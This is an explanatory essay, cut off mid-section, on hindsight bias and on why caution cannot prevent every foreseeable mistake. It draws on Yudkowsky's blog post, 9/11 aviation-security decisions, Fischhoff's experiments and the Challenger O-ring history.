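# Why caution cannot prevent every foreseeable mistake, and how too much of it can add errors

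## What does the argument claim?

People who manage risks, in an airline or a hospital or a spy agency, have to choose which dangers to act on before they know which ones are real. When something goes wrong, investigators go back over those choices, and they usually find a warning that somebody already had and a fix that would have cost little. It is natural to conclude that more caution would have prevented the disaster, and even that enough caution would prevent every disaster of the kind. A number of writers on risk and on intelligence work think this is a mistake. Their argument runs in four steps:

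1. Past mistakes look obvious to anyone who knows how things turned out.
2. A fair judge has to set the missed warning beside every other warning that looked equally serious at the time.
3. Acting on all of those warnings would have cost far more than the one fix.
4. Trying to act on them all anyway can produce new errors.

### Yudkowsky and the box-cutters

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) set out the first three steps in a blog post, *Hindsight bias*. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows the outcome. Yudkowsky argued that this bias also distorts people's sense of what safety costs. Looking back, they count only the cost of the precaution that turned out to matter, as when they ask why NASA did not simply fix the seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Nobody could have known beforehand that this was the precaution to take.

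The post's other example is September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Yudkowsky recalled thinking, shortly afterwards, that someone would now turn up minor intelligence warnings and people would start judging the attacks in hindsight. Such warnings surely existed, but the agencies probably also had minor warnings of Mafia activity and of nuclear material for sale. Because people do not see how many resources it would take to heed every such warning, they learn lessons that are too specific. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned box-cutters from aircraft, as though the absence of that one rule had been the problem. Yudkowsky would have preferred people to learn that effective caution takes a lot of resources, because it has to cover problems that do not look obvious yet.

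The box-cutter example needs a correction, which on the whole strengthens it. Box-cutters were already banned from the cabin on the day of the attacks, according to the 9/11 Commission staff's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*. The ban was in the airlines' own checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved. The same guide allowed pocket utility knives with blades under four inches, and it gave screeners no help in telling the two apart. The staff's best guess was that a number of the hijackers carried knives that the rules permitted.

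The real gap was the small knife, and a proposal to ban knives altogether had failed in 1993. According to the 9/11 Commission, it failed because small blades were hard to detect and a ban would have set off many more alarms over harmless objects and made congestion at checkpoints worse. In 1993 the choice was between longer queues at every checkpoint in the country and a danger that hardly anyone ranked near the top, though longer queues look trivial compared with September 11. In the week of the attacks, the Los Angeles Times, in *FAA's exception for knives puzzling to some*, traced the four-inch rule back to 1972 and noted that the many critical reports on aviation security had not made knives a major concern. Officials worried about bombs, which had killed far more people on aircraft than hijackers had.

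A rule about blades was also a narrow response to what had happened. Small knives were enough because the FAA had trained crews to give hijackers what they wanted and land the plane, on the assumption that hijackers want to negotiate. When someone proposed reinforced cockpit doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee answered that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

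Narrow lessons can also be hard to undo. In 2013 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to allow folding knives with blades under 2.36 inches through airport checkpoints. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*, it dropped the plan after lawmakers and flight attendants protested. They argued that the September 11 hijackers had carried small blades. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeated its 2007 advice that the TSA use sound evaluation methods when it changes the list of banned items.

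### The terms, with a frozen pipe

Suppose a family is going away for a week in January and could pay a plumber £80 to drain the water pipes. Draining them is a *precaution*, a step that someone takes, at some expense or inconvenience, to make a harm less likely or less severe. Delay counts too, so postponing the trip would also be a precaution. If the family leaves the pipes full and they freeze and burst, that is a *miss*, a real danger that nobody acted on. If the family has the pipes drained and the week turns out mild, that is a *false alarm*, a precaution against a danger that would not have materialised.

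Suppose the chance of a burst is 1 in 100 and the damage would cost £5,000. The *expected loss* is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, here £50. Draining the pipes cuts the chance only to 1 in 1,000, because plumbers sometimes miss a section. The remaining expected loss of £5 is the *residual risk*. Draining would cost the family £80 and reduce the expected loss by £45, so on these numbers they should not drain the pipes.

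A family that paid a plumber £80 to drain its pipes before each of a hundred such trips would spend £8,000 and avoid, on average, about £4,500 of damage. So not calling the plumber isn't a mistake, even if the pipes then burst and everyone compares the £80 fee with the £5,000 of damage and calls the family careless. The argument still allows plenty of caution. If hard frost is forecast and the chance of a burst rises to 1 in 20, the plumber removes £225 of expected loss for £80, and a family that does not call one has made a mistake.

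### "Which other 50 things?"

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader who signed as Andrew raised the natural objection. He suggested that hindsight is sometimes valid, since groups of people do make mistakes that better organisation and planning would have caught. He doubted that anyone had credible warnings of a Martian invasion, and wanted the FBI to do its best against al-Qaeda, the Mafia and nuclear smugglers alike. He also suspected Yudkowsky of a "bias-correction bias", which means assuming that a bias explains a criticism because it could.

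Yudkowsky answered that following up every warning of equal apparent severity would have been "a prohibitively expensive general policy". Before the attacks, nobody knew that the worry of the decade would be terrorism rather than an unpaid Russian officer launching a missile, a home biologist's virus, or an asteroid. A second reader, David Balan, objected that there seemed to be evidence that the people in charge of preventing terrorism had worried about something much like what happened, and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky asked in reply which other 50 things those people had been actively worried about.

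A later commenter objected that an outcome is evidence, so it is rational to revise an estimate after learning it. Another reader agreed. A burst pipe should make the family think bursts are more likely than it had supposed. The error is to believe that this should have been obvious to someone who did not yet have that evidence.

Yudkowsky asserted that the general policy would cost too much and never estimated the cost, so as a reply to Andrew this is incomplete. But the question about the other 50 things has an answer, at least in principle, and that is what makes the argument testable. Comparable warnings leave records, and someone can count them. Let *N* be the number of warnings that looked as serious as the missed one, *k* the number that harm actually followed, *c* the cost of acting on one warning, and *L* the loss that acting in time would avoid. Acting on all of them pays if

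*k* × *L* > *N* × *c*

or, put differently, if *k*/*N* is larger than *c*/*L*. The fraction *k*/*N* is the *base rate*, the share of comparable warnings that come true. Hindsight amounts to setting both *N* and *k* to one.

Some counts of the leads and warnings before September 11 exist, and the broad ones support Yudkowsky's argument. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell (2003) had made much the same argument four years earlier in *Connecting the Dots*. He noted that, according to a senator's report on the attacks, the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 unassigned leads going back to 1995. Gladwell guessed that no more than a few hundred were useful, or under one per cent. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, spoke of tens of thousands of threat warnings, probably hundreds of thousands, in testimony that appears in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*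 (2004).

The number of warnings before the September 11 attacks depends on how narrowly one counts them. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* reports that more than 40 articles in the president's daily intelligence briefs between January 20 and September 10, 2001 related to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. Only one of the first 36, on August 6, dealt mainly with a possible attack inside the United States. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reported that 52 of the FAA's 105 daily intelligence summaries from April to the eve of the attacks mentioned bin Laden or al-Qaeda, though mostly in connection with threats overseas. If one counts only reports of aircraft as weapons, the Commission's list is short enough for any government to follow up. It includes an uncorroborated 1998 report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and a captured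 plotter's account, in 1995, of talk about flying one into CIA headquarters. In 1999 the FAA's own analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as a scenario but judged it unlikely.

The result therefore depends on what counts as comparable, and limiting the comparison to aircraft is easy only for someone who already knows that the attackers used them. In March 2001 Clarke warned that terrorists might use a truck bomb near the White House, and called such bombs their "weapon of choice".

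The 9/11 Commission answered this better than Andrew did. After Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed a routine for finding dangerous possibilities: imagine how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify the telltale signs of the worst versions, collect intelligence on those signs, and put up defences. The routine doesn't require hindsight, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone had regularly applied it to al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. It concluded that the methods did not fail but "were not really tried". It also criticised agencies for assuming that fixing glaring vulnerabilities would be too costly. Some fixes look like a small burden even when judged as general policies. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department watchlist had some 60,000, including two of the hijackers.

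Even so, the Commission thought it unlikely that watchlisting alone would have stopped the attacks, and Clarke admitted that his own policy advice would not have stopped them either. The objection still shows that hindsight is valid when the critic can name a policy that someone could have adopted beforehand and kept up in every case it covered, despite the burden. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. When a reader asked about the physicist Richard Feynman's role in the Challenger inquiry, he replied that Feynman had done his best to talk about a general policy and had not merely asked why nobody fixed the seals.

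### When the cure adds errors

The fourth step comes from older work on intelligence failures, not from Yudkowsky's post, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case about safety in general. Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can prevent such failures. In his view, the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and merging agencies, either are impractical because leaders lack the time or "create new problems in the course of solving old ones". For example, a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, and people who have sat through many of them stop reacting. Gladwell writes that in the week before Pearl Harbor, the Pacific fleet checked seven reports of Japanese submarines, all of them false.

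Gladwell's most detailed example is Israel in 1973. Between January and October, the Egyptian army mobilised nineteen times without going to war, and then it attacked. Calling up Israel's citizen army in response was disruptive and expensive, and Israeli leaders feared that doing so against a bluff might provoke the war they wanted to avoid. Caution could plausibly add danger in this way, but it is less clear than Gladwell suggests that this risk justified waiting. One real attack after nineteen bluffs is a base rate of 1 in 20, which is high when the danger is a surprise invasion, and Gladwell gives no figure for what each call-up would have cost.

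### Three claims of different strength

It is easy to slide between three claims here, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that no finite amount of resources can prevent every mistake. To support it, someone has to list the plausible dangers, roughly estimate the money, time and attention needed to deal with each, and show that the total exceeds what is available. The FBI's pile of unassigned leads provides much of that support. But the claim is compatible with almost any view of how cautious people should be, since an agency that cannot do everything may still be doing far too little.

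A stronger claim is that people should judge a decision as a general policy, by asking whether acting on every similar warning would have been worthwhile. This is partly a view about fairness, which no experiment will settle. Applying it takes records from before the event that show what the decision-makers knew, what else they had to deal with, how often such warnings came true and what a response would have required. Ideally, someone who does not know the outcome decides which warnings are comparable. Forecasts written down in advance also help, as Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, the first commenter under the post, pointed out. The 1993 decision on knives looks defensible by this standard, but the 12-name list does not.

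The strongest claim is that extra caution can raise total harm. A family that leaves an electric heater running during a week away, to keep its pipes from freezing, reduces the risk of a flood but adds a risk of fire. One such example is enough to show that this is possible. To show that it happens on a scale that matters, researchers have to measure the harm a precaution prevented and the harm it caused, including harm to people far away, and compare the total with what happened before the precaution or in places that never adopted it. Such evidence is hard to get, because a prevented accident usually leaves no trace and a finding about one precaution is weak evidence about others. The comparison also averages harm over many trips, which assumes that a family whose house floods can repair it and go away again next winter, but nobody can recover from some losses.

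## Why do mistakes look obvious afterwards?

The first step of the argument is a psychological claim that researchers have been testing since the early 1970s. In the best-known test, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a little-known war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. According to the passage, there were only some 12,000 Gurkhas, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to war in the plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

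The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group had read only the passage. Four other groups had read it with an extra sentence at the end, giving one of these outcomes as the real one. The British won, so the extra sentence was false for three of those groups.

| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
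| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used the same design with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. That gave 24 comparisons, and in all of them the students who had read an ending thought it more likely than the students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The largest difference was 23.4 points, for the British victory, which is the example people usually quote. Only about 2% of the students who had read an ending called it certain, so "obvious" is too strong a word for what most of them felt.

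The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. In another sample, students rated each fact in the passage for relevance on a seven-point scale. The remark about officers learning caution averaged 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who read no ending. Similarly, a memo that pointed to an accident is likely to stand out more to someone going through old files afterwards than it did on the day it arrived.

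None of this proves that anyone made an error. A person who learns that the British won has learned something about British armies, and nobody can say what the true probability was in 1814. Fischhoff conceded this and ran two more experiments that did have a right answer. In one, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it. In the other, 94 students guessed what students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had said. If they had set the ending aside, their estimates would have matched those of people who had never read one. Their estimates for the reported ending were too high by an average of 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 points in the second. The second experiment is closer to an accident inquiry, where investigators have to work out how things looked to somebody else.

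The Gurkha story showed almost no hindsight effect in the first of these two experiments. Students who had read about a British victory and tried to ignore it gave that outcome a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who had not read about one. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to chance. The effect was larger when students guessed other people's answers, with reading about a British victory raising the estimate from 26.4% to 39.4%.

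### Remembering one's own predictions

Yudkowsky's post credits the Gurkha study to a paper by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. A commenter who looked it up correctly noted that it doesn't mention Gurkhas. The study is in the paper that Fischhoff wrote alone. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth studied how well people remember their own forecasts.

Students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They did this shortly before the visits, or in some cases months before. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once, and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates and then mark which events they thought had happened.

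For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were about two weeks apart and 84% when they were three months or more apart. For events they believed had not happened, 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

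As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. When the students later recalled their forecasts, most of these surprises had disappeared. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who do not remember being surprised have little reason to change how they make predictions. In a book on intelligence analysis that retells the experiment, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence adds that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events they are following.

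### The city that hired no bridge watcher

Courts regularly have to do what Fischhoff's students found hard. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on a real flood case. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates watch slides and listen to a half-hour tape about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river froze in winter and boats stopped running, so the city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge anyway. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. All the students therefore heard instructions to favour the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

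One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without one and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both versions.

At the hearing, 19 of 25 students (76%) thought that the operator was not worth the money. At the trial, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) found the city negligent. The 57% that Yudkowsky quotes for the unwarned group is the figure for the two trial groups combined.

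The planning group was probably closer to the truth, but only by a small margin. A meteorologist on the tape testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. If a flood needs high water, the yearly chance was about 8% at most, which is under the threshold. That is close enough that it was not absurd for a juror to disagree. Kamin and Rachlinski also say that part of the error may lie in foresight, because people may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet.

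The study is also limited because a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not, and because the students did not deliberate as a jury would. Each group had only about 25 people, so the test could easily have missed a 20-point drop in the share of negligence verdicts caused by the judge's warning. Still, Kamin and Rachlinski list several earlier experiments in which warnings had also failed, and Fischhoff's review of the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people has no discernible effect.

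### Do the results hold up?

Most of Fischhoff's groups had about 20 people, which is few by current standards. Two teams have recently repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and got different results.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran this experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. The two groups' averages were 0.60 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.60), so the average person who knows the ending gives it a higher probability than about 73% of the people who don't. The same team also repeated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people and found *d* = 0.40.

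Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) replicated the ignore-the-ending experiment with 431 people in Brazil, after registering their plan. Their main test found no difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. They also pooled all their comparisons, in an analysis they call exploratory, and got *d* = 0.12. At that size, the average person who knows the ending scores higher than about 55% of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Even this figure is uncertain, because the abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint. If the upper end is right, the lower end should be around −0.13, and the data would be compatible with no effect.

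An online atlas of replications lists another failed replication of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, by Pinto in 2024. But its result is worded almost identically to the one in the Brazilian abstract, so the two may well report the same data, and it would be unwise to count them as two failures against one success.

The case for hindsight bias doesn't rest on this one design, though it would now be in some trouble if it did. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites a review of 122 studies that concluded the bias occurs under some conditions, and a review of 95 that looked at what makes it stronger or weaker. Kamin and Rachlinski list experiments that found it in surgeons appraising cases, physicians assessing a diagnosis and nurses evaluating employees.

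The idea that hindsight bias is uniform and universal looks doubtful. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memory of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points, as the theory predicts. Yet once they knew the outcome, they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before.

So the first step of the argument holds in a weaker form. Knowing the outcome often makes it look more predictable than it was, but the effect is typically moderate and sometimes absent or reversed. That gives some support to Andrew's suspicion that people are too quick to attribute other people's criticism to a bias.

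### Good decisions that turn out badly

A person can judge the odds correctly and still be unfair to whoever took the gamble. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision worse because it turned out badly, even when the information behind it was the same. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic demonstration in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. The students gave better ratings to the decisions that succeeded.

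Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this with 692 people and a single case. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In some versions the man decides to go ahead, and in others his physician does. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed. Everyone rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

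The operation looks like a good bet on the numbers given. Even if only patients who survive it gain the extra five years, a 92% chance of 15 more years is worth 13.8 years on average, against 10 without surgery. Whether the man lives or dies does not change that calculation, but the ratings differed greatly between success and failure, by *d* = 0.77 to 1.1. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said one should not consider the outcome, although that estimate is imprecise.

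The effect was larger than in the original experiment, probably partly because the design changed. Baron and Hershey showed each student both outcomes, and some students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one outcome, which is also how people encounter accidents in real life.

Participants are unlikely to have misunderstood the risk, because they were told the 8% figure and had to answer a question about it correctly before going on. A physician may know things about a patient that the reader doesn't, which would make a death weak evidence of a poor decision. That may explain some of the difference when the physician decides, but it is a less natural explanation when the patient does.

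### What an accident really does show

Learning nothing from an accident would be just as wrong. The family that left its pipes full in January had a 1 in 100 chance of a burst. Suppose that figure was an average over two kinds of house. In 95% of houses the insulation is sound, and the chance of a burst during a January week away is 1 in 200. In the other 5% the insulation has a gap, and the chance is 1 in 10. The family doesn't know which kind it owns.

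Then the pipes burst. A burst is 20 times as likely in a house with a gap as in a sound one, because 1 in 10 is 20 times 1 in 200. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, works by multiplying odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the gap exists ÷ probability of the evidence if it doesn't)

The odds of a gap were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. If the family mends the pipe but leaves the insulation alone, the chance of another burst on next January's trip is

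0.51 × 1/10 + 0.49 × 1/200 ≈ 0.054

or about 1 in 19. The plumber would now remove about £240 of expected loss for the £80 fee, so the family should call.

The family can also reasonably conclude that its house was probably riskier than it thought last January, but not that it should have known this at the time. It would be wrong to raise its estimate of the risk above 1 in 19 and decide that the burst was bound to happen.

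How far one event should move an estimate depends on how much people knew before it. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets two of each colour. If every mix seemed equally likely at the start, a blue ball on the fifth draw should raise the estimated share of blue from 50% to 57%. After a thousand evenly split draws, one more blue ball should raise it only to about 50.05%. A single crash should therefore change people's minds a lot about a new kind of aircraft and very little about one that has flown for decades, unless the crash reveals something about its cause.

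An outcome can also be evidence about the person who made the decision. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision if bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. Its main example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case in which a police officer shot a driver and said the driver had made a quick movement, as if reaching for a gun. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver had no gun, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact was relevant because it could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

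The dissenters have a point, and it also applies to accident inquiries. After a pipe bursts, it is reasonable to look for a surveyor's letter about the insulation, because families with such a letter have more bursts than families without one. If the letter turns up, it changes our view of what the family could have known. But nobody can judge from the burst how alarming the letter would have looked when it arrived, among all the other letters that surveyors send.

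Learning and hindsight bias may be hard to separate in practice. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a preprint, describes experiments from 2023 in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true ones. Their memories of their own estimates shifted towards the true values, but they also became better at estimating new objects. Some hindsight bias may therefore be a side effect of learning, and a remedy that stopped people from learning would not be worth using.

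### What reduces the bias

Trying harder does not seem to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski, summarizing earlier work, report that paying people for unbiased answers did not help, nor did making the task more personally relevant, and that no known technique removed the bias completely.

The remedy with the best record in that summary is to make people argue for the outcome that did not occur. They seem to need to produce the arguments themselves. In the experiments that worked, participants had to state reasons why things might have turned out otherwise, or list facts that supported other outcomes. The Duluth judge only asked jurors to imagine alternatives, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that this is why the instruction made no difference. They suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write the alternatives down.

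It may also help to ask people for two separate estimates, one in hindsight and one in foresight. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome began by judging its likelihood in hindsight, and their average was 58.85%. When the researchers then asked for a foresight judgement, the average fell to 49.22%, very close to the 49.54% average for all the foresight judgements in the experiment. They did much better than Fischhoff's students, which suggests that at least some people can get back to the earlier view if the question makes the difference clear.

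Yudkowsky advised writing predictions down in advance. A written prediction stays the same, but it helps only if someone goes back and reads it. Fischhoff and Beyth compared students who had stated predictions before Nixon's trips with students who only imagined afterwards what they would have predicted. When the first group recalled their predictions, they were about as biased as the second group. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in a study that the psychologist Mark Rubin quotes in a newsletter, found no support for the idea that scientists who register their research plans in advance are less prone to hindsight bias about their results.

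A more drastic option is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the decision. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials, so that one jury decides whether the defendant took enough care before anyone tells it what happened. But the jury will guess that harm occurred, since people rarely sue when none has. An organisation that reviews its own decisions can avoid this problem more easily. It can give reviewers a set of old warnings without the outcomes, including some that came true and many that didn't, and ask which ones they would have paid to act on.

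## Could the Challenger disaster have been prevented at a reasonable price?

Yudkowsky's first example of a fix that looks cheap only in hindsight was fixing the seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals let hot gas through. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, the Commission thought managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". People tend to think an accident was predictable once they know the outcome, so the verdict needs checking against what was on file the day before the launch.

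### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Where two cases met, at a "field joint", the rim of one slotted into a groove in the other. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, with a layer of putty to keep the hot gas away from them. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring (the primary) into the gap. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed to seal.

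In a 1977 pressure test, the joint's metal walls bent apart, the opposite of what its designers expected, so the gap widened just when the rings had to fill it. According to the Rogers Commission, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable, and a 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, did not think the bending would cause significant problems, and the design did not change.

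In 1980 NASA listed the joint as a critical part, rated Criticality 1R. The 1 means that the part's failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and the R means that it has a backup. NASA removed the R in December 1982 because tests had shown that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent. The shuttle could then fly only with a waiver, a formal exemption from NASA's rule that such parts need a backup. Michael Weeks, the official who signed the waiver in March 1983, later said that people in the programme considered the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had.

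The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest damage ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Damage was then rare until February 1984, when it began to appear in at least one joint on most flights. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them. That April, a primary ring in one of the nozzle joints, at the booster's exhaust end, never sealed, and the gas also damaged the backup ring.

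Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded in July with a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which required reviewers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. At the end of July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to his vice-president that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that people could die. Thiokol set up a task force in August. In October a manager working with it, frustrated that other departments weren't cooperating, began a report with the word "HELP!"

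### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by telephone the evening before with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol said on the first call that the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. On the second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., the company recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, so that they would be no colder than on the coldest earlier flight.

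Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the primary ring would take longer to move into the gap. By the time that ring failed, the joint might have opened too far for the backup to work. He later compared the effect of the cold to pushing a brick into a crack rather than a sponge. His main evidence was the black grease on hardware from January 1985. In *Telecon Meeting*, he recalled that he was driven to oppose the launch by his memory of inspecting that hardware.

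The NASA managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. When someone pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, he replied that much more had got past them on the cold flight. Some test results also weighed against his concern. In two bench tests at 30°F a ring had sealed in time, and in other tests a ring still sealed after testers had cut 0.125 inches out of it, more than twice the worst damage seen in a field joint.

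George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was making up a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were getting nowhere. A senior manager then told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

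Lund later testified that NASA had always made the company prove it was ready to fly, but that this time he and his colleagues had to try to prove that the motor would fail, which they couldn't do. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. One of them, the launch director Gene Thomas, testified that with this information he would not have launched below 53°F, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

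### Which other 2,368 things?

Yudkowsky asked his critics what else the people responsible had been worrying about. For the shuttle, there is an official count of critical items. After the accident, NASA re-examined all the shuttle's critical parts, and a committee of outside experts audited the work. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the shuttle had 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items before the accident. By November 1987, NASA's estimate had risen to 4,686.

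The total rose because NASA had changed its counting rules, not because the shuttle had become twice as dangerous. NASA now listed individual components, even identical ones, and included pressure vessels, which it had previously left out. In one part of the main engines, the count went from 8 to 67. The total depends heavily on how finely someone divides up the machine, so neither figure is a count of separate dangers.

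The audit also found that Criticality 1 parts on the orbiter, the winged section that carried the crew, had failed 56 times in flight before the accident without ever leading to the worst case. So even the failure of such a part, which is much stronger evidence than a worrying memo, predicted disaster poorly. But 56 failures are few to judge by when the harm is the loss of a crew. If each failure had carried a 5% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been about a 1 in 18 chance of getting through all 56 without a loss.

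NASA's managers told the auditors that all these items deserved equal treatment, because the worst case was equally catastrophic for each. The Council disagreed and warned that giving them all equal attention "could be detrimental to safety", since some were extremely unlikely to fail and others were unlikely to do much harm if they did. Senior managers have limited time, and spending it on remote dangers leaves less for likely ones. The auditors also worried that technical details would get lost as thousands of cases moved up through the layers of review. They wanted NASA to rank the items by probability as well as by consequence.

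This supports the fourth step of the argument, that trying to heed every warning can produce new errors, but it is expert judgement, not a measurement. The auditors saw during the reviews how the workload could crowd out the important cases, but they did not trace an accident or a near miss to it. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) similarly reported that NASA circulated so much information internally, with so little indication of what mattered, that people had trouble picking out the important parts.

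Still, it would be fairer to compare the O-rings with other parts that had already given serious trouble than with all 2,369 items. A Criticality 1 label means that a failure would be terrible, but it doesn't indicate how likely one is. By 1985 the O-rings had a record of damage that nobody had predicted, they were under a formal launch constraint, and engineers were writing alarmed memos about them.

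There were certainly other concerns about the shuttle's safety. The House Committee was concerned about cracked turbine blades in the main engines and about the tyres, brakes and steering that the orbiter used for landing. The list of changes that NASA made mandatory before the next flight gives a better estimate of the total. It began with 90 items and grew to 159. According to the National Research Council, most of these were longstanding concerns that people had identified before the accident, from flight experience or engineering analysis. Only a handful originated in the new review of critical parts.

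So perhaps 150 other items needed attention at the same time as the seals. That estimate is probably too high, because NASA drew up the list after losing a crew, when it had every reason to include too many items rather than too few. Even so, an organisation can work through a list of that length in order of urgency, which it could hardly do with 2,369 parts that all have the same label.

NASA had not compared the seals with other dangers and decided that they could wait. The official justification for flying with the joint, written in December 1982, listed successful tests and flights. It left out the damage on the second flight, and nobody updated it as more damaged seals came back. Limited resources would be a good defence if NASA had weighed many dangers and chosen among them, but the defence is weaker because NASA had no formal method for choosing.

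### Did temperature stand out only afterwards?

The other cheap fix was to wait for a warmer day. One objection is that cold was only one of many possible problems, and that people singled it out because they knew the outcome.

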